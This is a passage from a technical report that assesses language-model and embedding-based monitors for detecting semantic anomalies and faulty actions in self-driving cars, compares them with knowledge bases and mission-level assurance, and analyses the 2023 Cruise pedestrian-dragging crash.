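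### Billboards that were not there

Many of the false alarms came from the detector rather than the language model. OWL-ViT, which was trained on real photographs, made mistakes on CARLA's artificial images. It often labeled objects as being on a billboard in scenes without one. In one case it labeled a real stop sign as an image of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi and colleagues suspect that the lighting made the background look like a flat surface.

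The language model's reasoning about these phantom billboards could be sensible, like that of Gilpin's monitor about the hamburger, but it started from a false description. The milder consequence is a needless alarm, but if the car used the monitor's reasons to overrule its planner, it could drive past a real stop sign because the monitor had described it as a picture.

When the researchers gave the language model correct descriptions, it caught all 50 anomalies and its false-alarm rate fell from 22% to 8%, which is still nearly ten false alarms a minute.

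The monitor was also very poor at finding ordinary perception errors, such as misclassified objects or misplaced boxes. It flagged 9% of them and raised false alarms on 42% of the moments when perception was correct. With a similar false-alarm rate, SCOD caught 80%. The language model did worse than random alarms, perhaps because wrong detections usually produce ordinary phrases, such as "a parked bus" for a parked van. A car would therefore need both kinds of monitor.

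An experiment with a simulated robot arm shows another limit. The arm had to put coloured blocks into bowls while an object that resembled a block or bowl, such as a spatula with a purple head, lay on the table. The language model flagged 86% of these objects, compared with 51% for an autoencoder. But its alarms did not predict when the objects would make the arm fail, since it raised an alarm in 83% of the trials in which the arm failed and in 90% of those in which it succeeded.

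### A fast comparison followed by slower reasoning

Language models can take seconds to write out their reasoning, which is a long time for a moving car. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* addresses this delay with AESOP, a system that first makes a quick comparison with past experience and starts the slow reasoning only when something looks unusual.

The quick comparison uses embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes to represent a text or image, and similar meanings tend to produce similar lists. AESOP stores the embeddings *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ of scenes that the system has handled safely. In the simplest version, the anomaly score of a new embedding *e* is

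*s*(*e*) = − maxᵢ (*eᵢ* · *e*) / (‖*eᵢ*‖ ‖*e*‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score is therefore low when at least one stored scene closely resembles the new one.

Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and AESOP had stored two ordinary scenes, (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). A new scene at (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with one stored scene and 0.96 with the other, so its score is −0.96. Another new scene at (−0.6, 0.8) has cosines of −0.6 and 0, so its score is 0. With a threshold of −0.9, only the scene at (−0.6, 0.8) would trigger an alarm.

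AESOP scores each stored scene against all the others and then, like SelfOracle, sets its threshold at the 95% mark. In the main experiments, it computed the score from the five closest scenes instead of only the closest.

This is a distance-based monitor, but it can measure the distance between descriptions instead of images. "Stop sign" and "stop sign on a billboard" may be far apart as descriptions even if an object detector produces nearly the same features for both. The method needs a broad range of ordinary scenes for comparison, but no examples of anomalies. In tests with written scenarios, accuracy rose as the stored scenes covered more of the ordinary objects and situations the robot could encounter.

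Unfamiliar things are often harmless, so after the quick alarm goes off, a larger language model decides whether a fallback is needed and, if so, which one. In written scenarios about an air taxi, GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting called for a fallback in 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. In a test with a real drone, a keyboard on the ground triggered the alarm, and the language model correctly decided that the drone could land as planned.

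### Keeping the fallback within reach

A fallback is useless if the vehicle can no longer carry it out by the time the language model answers. AESOP's planner therefore computes one path towards the vehicle's goal and several recovery paths, each ending in a different safe region. If the language model needs at most *K* time steps to answer, the planner requires the recovery paths to share the same control commands during those steps:

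*uᵢ*(*k*) = *uⱼ*(*k*) for every pair of fallbacks *i* and *j*, while the vehicle waits

After an alarm, the vehicle follows the shared part of these paths. When the answer arrives, the vehicle can still take any of the paths or return to its original route.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second might have two options: stop in its lane or pull into a rest area 60 metres ahead. If it kept its speed for 1.5 seconds while waiting for an answer, it would cover 30 metres. It would then need another 42 metres to stop within the braking limits of Uber's test car, so it would overshoot the rest area. The planner would instead slow the car as soon as the alarm sounded, to keep both options open.

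The paper proves that the vehicle will reach the chosen safe region within a fixed time. The proof assumes that the planner has a workable recovery path at the start, that its model of the vehicle's motion is correct, and that the answer arrives within *K* steps. The proof doesn't guarantee that the quick comparison will detect the anomaly or that the language model will choose the right fallback.

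In 500 simulated drone flights, AESOP always reached the region that the language model chose. A planner that maintained recovery paths but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of flights, and one that began planning a recovery only after the answer arrived succeeded in 15%. The simulations assumed that the model would answer within 1.5 seconds. On the computer used for the real drone, object detection and the smaller embedding model, MPNet, together took about 0.05 seconds. Queries to remote models averaged 3.1 seconds for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 18.9 seconds for GPT-4 with chain-of-thought prompting, so the delay that the planner must allow for depends heavily on the model.

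The planner has flown drones but not driven cars. For driving, the paper tested only anomaly detection, using the CARLA scenes of Elhafsi and colleagues:

| Monitor | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet embeddings of correct descriptions | 69% | 5% |
| Mistral embeddings of correct descriptions | 95% | 5% |
| CLIP embeddings of images | 86% | 5% |
| CLIP, with only images from other routes stored | 99% | 57% |
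| GPT-4V, immediate verdict | 97% | 27% |
| GPT-4V, chain-of-thought | 89% | 10% |

Mistral, an open model with about seven billion parameters, gave the best overall result without writing out any reasoning. But it worked from correct descriptions, which a real car can't count on.

The two rows for CLIP show how much the stored scenes matter. For the 86% result, the stored images included ordinary views from the routes where the anomalies appeared. When the researchers stored only images from routes without anomalies, the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 57%, because CLIP also responded to harmless differences in scenery. A car entering a new neighbourhood could face the same problem. According to the paper, comparing descriptions avoided it, because a new street with ordinary objects produces much the same phrases as a familiar one.

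### Embeddings of objects instead of whole scenes

*Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, from May 2025, does not use descriptions. It divides each image into 256 patches and uses DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, to compute an embedding for each. One version compares these patches with patches from ordinary drives. The other first finds the outlines of objects and averages the embeddings within each outline. Both then discard small isolated alarms. The results show where in the image the anomaly is, which a single score for the whole scene would not.

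The paper tested both versions and GPT-4o on the same set of CARLA scenarios as the earlier work, counting each frame separately:

| Monitor | Trucks | Billboards | Strange objects | All anomalies | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 12% | 62% | 33% | 3% |
| Patches | 37% | 4% | 57% | 36% | 36% |
| Whole objects | 54% | 17% | 37% | 44% | 17% |

Comparing patches was no better overall than raising alarms at random: it flagged 36% of frames with an anomaly and 36% of those without one. It sometimes flagged the Cybertruck because the stored images didn't include that vehicle, rather than because of the traffic light on it. Comparing whole objects worked better on trucks but still missed most frames with a billboard.

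The figures aren't directly comparable with the 94% that Elhafsi and colleagues reported for billboards, because a monitor that flags 12% of frames can still flag most billboards at some point as the car approaches. If each frame had an independent 12% chance of being flagged, the monitor would catch about 72% of billboards within ten frames. Successive frames look very similar, so the real figure would probably be lower.

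GPT-4V, which is older than GPT-4o, had a recall of 89% to 97% in AESOP's tests on scenes from the same source. The newer model seems unlikely to have been so much worse at understanding images, so differences in prompts, frame selection and scoring probably explain much of the gap. We therefore can't tell much from a single recall figure about how well a model would do in a car.

### Real failures and real photographs

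Loukas and colleagues moved from simulation to photographs of 12 situations that had reportedly caused real self-driving failures. These included a truck carrying traffic lights, lines of road salt that looked like lane markings, a picture of cyclists in an advertisement on the back of a vehicle, and a panel painted to look like the road ahead. OWL-ViT described each photograph, and four language models judged the descriptions and output a confidence that the scene was an anomaly.

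| Scene | Mixtral | Qwen2.5 | Nemotron | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck carrying traffic lights | 85% | 60% | 18% | 85% |
| Stop signs printed on a truck | 90% | 14% | 45% | 95% |
| Advertisement showing cyclists | 5% | 10% | 6% | 90% |
| Officer directing traffic | 85% | 5% | 82% | 10% |

The models got the same descriptions but often disagreed completely. Across the 12 scenes, 10 of the 48 confidence scores were below 50%. A carmaker would have to choose one model, or a way of combining several, without knowing which would be right about the next strange scene.

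The monitor also had a great deal of help in the test. The researchers added 12 phrases to the detector's vocabulary, one for each situation, and used a separate confidence threshold for them. One phrase was "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", and another described a truck with printed graphics resembling stop signs. By the definition used here, this isn't detection without prior examples, because the researchers had described each error before the monitor looked for it.

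Even these phrases could miss the dangerous part of a scene. In one picture, water spray hid a pedestrian dummy, but the matching phrase mentioned only road workers spraying water. An alarm there would be useful, but the language model would get no information about the pedestrian. The paper also reports no results on normal scenes, so a program that labeled everything an anomaly would have got a perfect score.

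Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection*, used a much larger set of real photographs from CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes. They asked more than 30 vision-language models whether each scene was anomalous. GPT-5 found 77% of the anomalies, taking an average of 28.7 seconds per response, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found 70%, taking 24.9 seconds. Claude Opus 4.1 found only 38%. Stronger general models have appeared since, so these figures may understate what such models can do now.

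Their own method, SAVANT, first has the model describe four aspects of the scene separately: the street, the signs and other infrastructure, the things that can move, and the weather and light. The model then judges the image together with these descriptions. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, recall rose from 62% for the plain question to 90%. The false-alarm rate, calculated from the published recall and precision, rose from about 16% to 20%, but fell to about 13% when the researchers also used a program to improve the prompts, so the gain didn't come simply from raising more alarms. With the improved prompts, SAVANT needed five queries and about 18 seconds per image.

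To make the monitor faster, the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 4,000 labelled photographs. Training raised the share of anomalies it found from 48% to 91%, and the share of all images it got right from 55% to 94%. The trained model needed only 0.08 seconds per image, which would suit a moving car. However, the training photographs included many labelled anomalies, so the model had already seen the broad types of anomaly, though a particular combination might still be new to it.

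The labels are another reason for caution. Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them, and two people reviewed and corrected the drafts. People can easily accept a plausible label that they wouldn't have chosen themselves. That would favour both Gemini and a model trained on the corrected labels. The labels also count unusual weather and lighting as anomalies, so a high overall score doesn't show how a model would handle a stop sign on a billboard.

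### A half-second check in 2026

*A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vision-language model could check a scene once or twice a second. The model was Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1-7B, which had extra training on robotics. An unoptimised version took about 25 seconds per frame on a powerful graphics card. Faster software and suitable number formats cut this to about half a second.

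On video clips from practice material for the UK driving test, the model found 77% of the hazards but also raised an alarm on 47% of the normal clips. The hazards were ordinary developing ones, a different problem from traffic lights on a truck. The study's other images showed damaged roads. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test misread traffic signals or similar anomalies.

They set a target of at least 90% recall and at least 80% precision, the share of alarms that are correct. They consider the precision target met because precision was 83% on still images, but 79% of those images showed damage, so raising an alarm on every image would have given 79% precision. On video, precision was only 38%. They do conclude that the system must not be a car's only safety layer.

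NF4, a format that saves memory by storing each of the model's numbers in four bits, gave the best results on still images but cut recall on video from 77% to 11%. Engineers who compressed a monitor to fit a car's computer and tested it only on photographs could therefore install one that missed most hazards.

### Compared with a hand-built knowledge base

The main advantage of a language model is that it can use knowledge of many subjects without anyone writing it down as rules. ConceptNet records what kind of thing a mailbox is, but Gilpin still had to write the constraint that objects don't move by themselves. To handle the 12 scenes that Loukas and colleagues collected, she would need further rules about advertising, road salt, hand signals and much else.

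Rules are more consistent than language models. Gilpin's monitor reaches the same verdict from the same facts, whatever their order. Elhafsi and colleagues found that rearranging the phrases in a description could reverse the language model's verdict. In one scene, the model raised an alarm because a building by the road might block the view, though it usually accepted such buildings. In another, it raised no alarm about a stop sign on a billboard, on the grounds that a car should obey stop signs. Brusnicki and colleagues set their model to always choose its most likely output. This makes a model repeat its answer to an identical input, but a trivial change to the input can still change the answer.

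Mistakes are also easier to fix in a knowledge base than in a language model. An engineer can delete the link that makes a hamburger an animal and then check which other verdicts change. A language model has no single entry to delete, and though its developers can change the prompt or train it further, either could affect its answers about unrelated scenes.

Looking up facts and applying a few rules should take little computing time, although Gilpin's tests don't give a speed for comparison. Language models vary widely in speed. At 20 metres per second, a car travels about one metre while AESOP computes and compares an embedding, 10 metres during a check by Cosmos, and more than 500 metres while waiting for GPT-5. The fast options each have a drawback, since embeddings don't supply written reasons and the fast version of Qwen needed labelled anomalies.

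Neither source of knowledge removes the need for accurate perception. Gilpin's monitor and the text-based monitors can only reason about what a description contains. Models that take images directly avoid a fixed vocabulary, but they can still draw the wrong conclusion from what they recognise. In the billboard scene, GPT-4o correctly identified a billboard with a stop sign message, but it wrongly treated the billboard as irrelevant to the car and called the scene normal.

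It is debatable whether this was a mistake about the world. A human driver would also consider the billboard harmless. It is dangerous only because some driving software brakes for it, so the monitor needs information about the car as well as about billboards. Elhafsi and colleagues suggest training the language model on data about the particular system or giving it the car's state and actions. This would help with weaknesses that engineers have already found. But as the model learns more about known errors, its success becomes weaker evidence that it could recognise a new one.

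### Whether the incidents were new to the models

Elhafsi and colleagues used text-davinci-003, which OpenAI released in late 2022. Futurism's reports had appeared more than a year earlier, so the model's training text may have included them.

Later models had even more opportunity to learn about the two incidents in training. The 2023 paper by Elhafsi and colleagues describes both, explains why they confuse cars and prints the full prompt. The 2025 tests used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024. Brusnicki and colleagues used photographs from CODA, a dataset published in 2022, so some of the models they compared may have been trained on the images, though not on the new labels.

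A model may fail to recognise an error even when its training text includes public descriptions of it. GPT-4o flagged only 12% of the frames with a stop sign on a billboard, years after the incident became public. If GPT-4o had learned about the case, that knowledge helped little when the prompt didn't mention billboards and the sign was one object among many.

The model could answer correctly by remembering the Tesla incident or by knowing that a picture of a sign doesn't direct traffic. Only that general knowledge would help it with a stop sign on a bus shelter, a T-shirt or a child's drawing taped to a window. We can't tell from the original test which one the model used. It also caught all 15 of the test's strange objects, which are less likely to have come from news reports about self-driving cars, but an elephant on the road is much easier to recognise as unusual than a printed sign.

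So the test doesn't show that the errors were unseen in the strictest sense, because they may have appeared in the model's training text. A stronger test would fix the model, prompt and vocabulary first, then use kinds of error that became known only after the model's training ended. It would also include similar but harmless scenes, so that a model couldn't succeed by flagging everything unusual.

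Existing collections could provide a weaker check. Adejumo and colleagues, whose monitor compares the scene with the vehicle's action, based 42 of their 112 scenarios on documented incidents. If a model did much better on those than on the other 70, memory could explain the difference, but the documented incidents might also be easier to recognise.

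## Stopping for a painted sign, driving over a fire hose: judging the vehicle's action

A car should drive past a stop sign pictured on a billboard, and it should stop for a charged fire hose (one full of water under pressure) lying across its lane. Both scenes are odd, but the mistake would be stopping for the sign or driving over the hose, so a monitor can't detect a mistake by judging the scene alone.

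The monitors in the previous section judged only the scene. Runwal and colleagues, for example, asked a model whether the scene violated normal driving expectations and allowed it to answer only "Anomaly" or "Normal". An alarm from such a monitor means that a car could make an error in the scene, but doesn't show whether this car has made one.

Adejumo and colleagues, from the same research group as Runwal, judge the scene and the vehicle's response together. They define an anomaly as a mismatch between the action the scene requires and the action the vehicle takes. In this report's terms, their monitor looks for failures rather than errors. When a car stops for a billboard, the monitor doesn't have to determine whether perception or planning was at fault, but it also can't detect an error inside the software until the car acts on it.

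### Scenarios in pairs

Each of their 112 scenarios takes a familiar object, moves it or something that looks like it to an unusual place, and describes a right and a wrong response. Here are two of them:

| Scene | Right response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| A charged fire hose lies across an active lane | Stop before the hose and wait to be waved through | Treat the hose as debris and drive over it |
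| A video billboard shows a life-size car with glowing brake lights at night | Keep the same speed and lane | Brake for a car that isn't there |

The fire hose example has a real counterpart. The San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2022) describes a driverless car that stopped in front of charged hoses and then drove over them at about 10 to 15 mph. *Protest of Cruise LLC Tier 2 Advice Letter* (2023), from the city's transport agency, SFMTA, identifies the operator as Cruise.

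Footage of such scenes is rare, and nobody can safely stage enough of the wrong responses, so the researchers generated the videos with Cosmos 3, an Nvidia model that produces video from text. They rendered each scenario once with the right response and once with the wrong one, and varied the weather, lighting and setting. Reviewers rejected clips that had visible defects or didn't show the intended action. Most clips last five seconds. The main test used 235 clips from 15 families of scenarios.

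Cosmos 3 also estimated the car's speed and heading from each finished video, five times a second. These estimates are good enough to distinguish a car that stops from one that keeps going, but they are not calibrated measurements of speed.

### Predicting the action before the outcome

The monitor works in two stages. In the first, a vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, uses part of the clip to predict which of four actions a correct driver would take: Continue, Slow, Stop or Wait.

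The model doesn't get to watch the ending. If *T* is the length of the clip, the excerpt ends at *t*\* = *T* − 2.5 seconds and starts up to 2.5 seconds earlier:

*W* = *V*[ max(0, *t*\* − 2.5), *t*\* ]

For a five-second clip this is the first half. For an eight-second clip it is the stretch from 3.0 to 5.5 seconds.

The cutoff is needed because a model shown a car stopping may infer that the car had to stop. Adejumo and colleagues tested for this effect by comparing models on 72 clips, with and without the ending. InternVL3.5, one of the models they decided against, predicted the exact action in 22 clips from the early excerpt and in 39 from the full clip. The Qwen model's count went from 31 to 30. InternVL3.5 may have inferred the answer from the car's behaviour, though the full clip also shows more of the scene. The cutoff is imperfect because a car may already be slowing before it.

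The best model on this test named the exact action in only 31 of 72 clips. Training for driving didn't help. A version of Cosmos 3 tuned for driving got 18 right, and a larger version got 8.

The prompt also contains what the researchers call a depiction guard, an instruction to distinguish physical hazards from pictures of them.

### The compatibility rule

In the second stage, a program sorts the car's estimated motion into one of five classes: continued, slowed, stopped, waited or moved off. It then describes the motion in a sentence, and the language model compares this with its earlier prediction. Let *ê* be the predicted action, *c*(*a*) the class of the actual motion *a*, and *M*(*ê*) the set of motions compatible with the prediction. The monitor raises an alarm when

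*c*(*a*) ∉ *M*(*ê*)

The sets are as follows:

| Predicted action | Compatible motions |
|---|---|
| Continue | continued, slowed |
| Slow | continued, slowed |
| Stop | stopped, waited |
| Wait | waited |

In one clip, a highway runs under a billboard that shows a stop sign. From the early excerpt, the model concluded that the sign was only an image and "commands no action", partly because nobody would mount a real stop sign above a free-flowing highway. It predicted Continue. The program then reported that the car had slowed from about 45 mph to a stop. "Stopped" is not in *M*(Continue), so the monitor raised an alarm. If the car had kept going at 45 mph, the verdict would have been normal.

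In the previous section, GPT-4o also treated a stop sign on a billboard as irrelevant to the car, and so called the scene normal. In this design the same judgement exposes the car's mistake, because the alarm depends on what the car did. The monitor doesn't need to guess which billboards might confuse a particular car's software.

A wrong prediction, however, can cause both a missed error and a false alarm. If the model had predicted Stop, the monitor would have classified the car's stop on the highway as correct and raised an alarm about the car that correctly drove on.

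The rule is also coarse. Because Continue and Slow accept the same motions, a car passes as normal if it brakes sharply from 60 to 30 mph for a picture of brake lights without stopping, or if it keeps its speed where it should have slowed down. No set of accepted motions contains "moved off", so the monitor flags every car whose motion is classified that way, whatever the scene requires. This would catch a car that stopped at a fire hose and then drove over it, if the program classified the motion as "moved off", but it would also flag a car pulling away correctly at a green light.

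### What the two stages added

For comparison, the researchers asked the same model for a verdict in a single step from the video alone, without the estimated motion or the rule. They also tested a version of their monitor in which each clip's excerpt ended at a decision time marked by hand.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video only, one stage | 74.5% | 0.536 | 0.928 |
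| Two stages, fixed cutoff | 83.0% | 0.773 | 0.880 |
| Two stages, annotated decision times | 82.1% | 0.764 | 0.872 |

Knowing the decision time didn't help the two-stage monitor, which is encouraging, since nobody will be marking decision times on the road.

The improvement over the one-stage monitor is less certain than it looks from the percentages. Adejumo and colleagues compared verdicts clip by clip only for the variant with annotated times. That variant corrected 44 of the one-stage monitor's mistakes but got 26 clips wrong that the one-stage monitor had got right. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 4% of the time if the clips were independent, but they come from 15 families, and verdicts within a family tend to be right or wrong together. One family, built around a mural, accounted for 21 of the variant's 42 errors. The variant was right on 10 of that family's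 31 clips, and the one-stage monitor on 19. On the other 204 clips, the variant was right about 90% of the time and the one-stage monitor about 76%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from comparing the action with the scene. The two-stage monitor had the estimated motion and the rule, which the one-stage monitor lacked, and it reasoned in a different order. The right and wrong versions of a scenario are separate videos, so they may also differ in ways unrelated to the car's response. A cleaner experiment would keep the video excerpt fixed and change only the motion record. The verdict on the billboard clip, for example, should flip when "stopped" becomes "continued". The researchers note that their study lacks this experiment.

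They did test the second stage separately, on 80 clips with the predictions held fixed. When the model received the motion as raw numbers and compared it freely, the final verdict was right on 49 clips. Adding the rule raised this to 54, and replacing the numbers with a sentence describing the motion raised it to 67. In the main test, the model applied the rule correctly in 180 of the 181 cases where its prediction was acceptable. A few lines of ordinary code could do this step without mistakes, so the language model is needed only for the prediction.

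### Needless stops and missed hazards

In 70 of the 110 anomalous clips, the car reacts to something harmless, such as a picture of a stop sign. In the other 40, it fails to react to a real but unusual-looking hazard. The variant with annotated decision times caught 65 of the 70 needless reactions (93%) but only 19 of the 40 missed hazards (48%). The researchers give no such breakdown for the main version.

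Part of this difference could come from a tendency to predict Continue. A monitor that always predicted Continue would flag every needless stop but miss every car that failed to stop for a hazard. The real monitor caught some of these failures, so it didn't always predict Continue. Measuring the tendency would require knowing how often the monitor wrongly flagged a car that had rightly stopped for a hazard, and the paper doesn't break down the variant's 16 false alarms this way.

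The depiction guard probably contributed too. It is an advance instruction that some apparent hazards are only pictures, which is the main fact needed to judge a billboard. No comparable instruction covers a flat strip on the road that may be a hose in use. With reasoning switched on, the guard raised the one-stage monitor's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%, but this gain may shrink on new scenarios because the researchers chose the guard from more than 30 wordings by testing them on the same 235 clips. By the definition used here, a monitor with this guard does not detect pictures of signs without prior examples, because someone has written an instruction for that type of error. The fire hose is the fairer test of commonsense knowledge, and the monitor did poorly on missed hazards like it.

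The hazards may also require more knowledge. To ignore the billboard, a driver only needs to know that pictures of signs don't direct traffic. To stop for the hose, a driver has to notice something odd, recognise it as a hose, see that it is charged, infer that firefighters are using it and know that a car should not cross it.

Earlier results show a similar gap between noticing what is unusual and choosing a safe action. In *Generating Out-Of-Distribution Scenarios Using Language Models*, Aasi, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) simulated unusual driving scenes, including fog, debris, police checkpoints and wrong-way drivers. They showed three vision-language models the first, middle and last frames of each scene, and asked what was unusual and which action from a list would avoid a collision.

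| Model | Identified what was unusual | Chose a safe action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 80.8% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9% | 50.8% |

These models are two years old, and newer ones would probably score higher on both questions. But Adejumo and colleagues used a 2026 model and still found the required action hard to predict, especially for hazards.

This kind of commonsense therefore works better as a safeguard against needless stops than against driving through hazards. A needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, particularly on a highway, but driving through a hazard is usually worse, and the monitor missed more than half of those cases. Even using the monitor only to cancel needless stops would be risky. When it fails to flag a car that drove past a hazard, the model has usually predicted Continue or Slow, and the same prediction would have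 led it to flag a stop as an error. The monitor could therefore cancel a necessary stop and send the car into the hazard.

Timing makes the imbalance worse. An alarm about a needless stop can still be useful after the car has stopped, because the car can start moving again. But the monitor can raise an alarm about a missed hazard only after the car has failed to react, and by then the car may have crossed the hose. The prediction "Stop" could warn the planner earlier, but that warning would rely entirely on the monitor's weaker stage.

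### Training on the same scenarios and on new ones

Prediction is the weak stage, so an obvious remedy is to train the model on it. Adejumo and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation, which adds a small set of adjustable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones unchanged. They tested the resulting model in two ways.

In one test, they split the clips so that different versions of the same scenario could appear in both the training and test data. For instance, the monitor might train on a billboard in sunshine and be tested on the same billboard scenario in rain. Its accuracy was 0.936. In the other test, they held out whole groups of scenes, so the monitor had to judge scenarios it had not seen in training. Its accuracy fell to 0.736 or 0.728, depending on the style of answer they trained it to give.

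The untrained model had scored 0.821 in the same two-stage setup. Training therefore made the monitor worse on new scenarios, even though it looked much better on familiar ones. The model had presumably learned which answer went with which scenario rather than how to work out the answer, which is not surprising with only 15 families to learn from. More varied scenarios might give a better result.

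Only the test with held-out scenes shows whether a monitor can recognise new errors. A developer who shuffled all the clips before dividing them into training and test sets would report 94% and could truthfully say that no test clip had appeared in training, but the high score would still depend on the monitor having trained on other examples of each scenario.

### From recorded clips to a moving car

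Nobody has tried this monitor in a car, and its slowness is an immediate obstacle. In the variant with annotated decision times, it took a median of 46.9 seconds to go from input to verdict on an H200, a powerful Nvidia data-centre processor. One clip in ten took more than 110 seconds. A car moving at 20 metres per second would travel about 940 metres in the median time.

The model spends much of this time writing out its reasoning. The monitor by Runwal and colleagues needs only half a second, partly because it limits the output to three tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The same limit would reduce accuracy here, since the one-stage monitor's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 62.1% without written reasoning. A smaller or faster model might close some of the gap in speed.

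The test clips also made the monitor's task easier than a real drive would. Each clip contains one event and has a known end, so the monitor can place its cutoff 2.5 seconds before that end. On a real drive, which has no such endpoint, software would have to determine when to ask for a prediction and when the car had finished responding, and the study did not test this. It is also unclear how well results on generated video carry over to real cameras, since even the clips based on documented incidents are generated. Small changes in the input mattered a good deal. Enlarging the video from 832 × 480 to 1248 × 720 pixels, which adds no detail, raised the one-stage monitor's accuracy on 72 clips from 61% to 74%.

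Finally, the researchers judged completed recordings, so no alarm changed what a car did. A closed-loop test, in which the car responds to the alarm and its response changes the scene, would show whether the alarms prevent harm or cause new problems.

### Checking a command before the car carries it out

Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, intervene earlier. Their monitor checks each high-level command, such as a change of lane or speed, before the car carries it out. It predicts the car's state several steps ahead and accepts the command only if every predicted state meets two sets of conditions:

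*A* = *S*ₚ ∩ *S*ₘ

*S*ₚ contains the states that are safe for driving, with enough distance from other vehicles and the edge of the road. *S*ₘ contains the states from which the car can still complete its mission by visiting the required checkpoints and reaching its goal on the remaining fuel, without entering restricted areas. If a predicted state falls outside *A*, the car falls back to staying in its lane and slowing down.

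The second set matters because a bad command can still be safe in the ordinary sense. For example, a car that skips a required checkpoint may never come near another vehicle. In 108 simulated drives with deliberately faulty commands, monitors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults. Tsai and Hariri's monitor detected them in 59% of the drives and raised the share of successful missions from 0.44 to 0.73. Each check took 0.080 milliseconds.

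Predicting further ahead made the monitor more useful, up to a point. With one predicted step, 52% of missions succeeded and the car needed about 17 fallbacks per drive. With four steps, 72% succeeded with about five fallbacks, but the monitor also rejected 8% of feasible commands in drives without faults. In all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the car had switched to its fallback of slowing down in the lane but still couldn't recover, often because of dense traffic.

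Tsai and Hariri's monitor is fast because it skips the hard part of what Adejumo and colleagues attempt, which is interpreting the scene. It can do so because the mission already defines where the car may not go. It would keep a car off a fire hose only if someone had marked that stretch of road as restricted. The simulated faults also closely matched the conditions it checks: skipped checkpoints, entry into restricted areas and delays that made the mission impossible. Its rules can catch a bad command whatever caused it, much as Gilpin's rule about movement covers objects she never considered. But a needless stop for a billboard would pass the check if the stop looked safe and left enough fuel to finish the trip.

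## Dragged pedestrian, school buses and flooded roads: unexpected failures in robotaxi service

Tsai and Hariri, like most researchers who test monitors, chose the faults for their tests. Driverless taxis in American cities have had unplanned failures, and three are unusually well documented. Much of the documentation comes from recall reports, which a company must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, when it finds a safety defect in its vehicles. The report counts as a recall even if the remedy is a software update that the company has already installed.

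### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car, which belonged to the General Motors (GM) subsidiary Cruise, hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it.

Cruise (2024) published an investigation report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent as an appendix. Neither is fully independent. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise, which blacked out much of the technical detail before publication. The safety engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged the timelines scattered through the two documents. The main events were these:

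| Seconds from impact | Event | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk against the signal | Soon predicts that she will cross the car's lane |
| −4.8 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that fit a collision |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | No prediction that either will enter the car's lane |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead | Tracks her only intermittently |
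| −0.25 | The car begins to brake and steer away | Occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her at 18.6 mph | A side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops | Not an acceptable place to stop |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her | Pulling over |
| 5.8 | The car is still dragging her | Wheel speeds that do not match |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | A degraded state |

The software had recognised the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It predicted her path and the Nissan's, but checked only whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, not whether they might hit each other.

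The software then misclassified the frontal impact as a side impact. It located collisions by checking where nearby objects had been just before. By then the woman was so close to the car that its lidar could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, and the resulting track put her beside the car. The software would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it responded to the supposed side impact by trying to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge labelled wrongly, so the software ruled out stopping there and drove on.

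How the software labeled the pedestrian made no difference to this choice. After a collision, Cruise's software treated everything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian, so Exponent rules out the intermittent classification as a cause of the second movement. A monitor that checked labels might have helped in Tempe, but here the software was wrong about where the pedestrian was.

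The car dragged her about 20 feet. Her body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel turned out of step with the others. The car's diagnostics classified the mismatch as a malfunction and stopped the car. According to the Quinn Emanuel report, the car could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. So a simple runtime monitor limited the harm, although nobody had designed it with a trapped pedestrian in mind. But an engineer who read only the monitor's output would have looked for a fault in the wheels.

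Exponent suggests in its summary that the car might have hit the woman even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's calculation that the car would have missed her if it had started braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the car did, so the software had about 2.1 seconds to recognise the danger and start braking. Exponent estimates that human drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so most people would probably have hit her too, but a computer can respond faster than that.

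### How Cruise learned of the dragging

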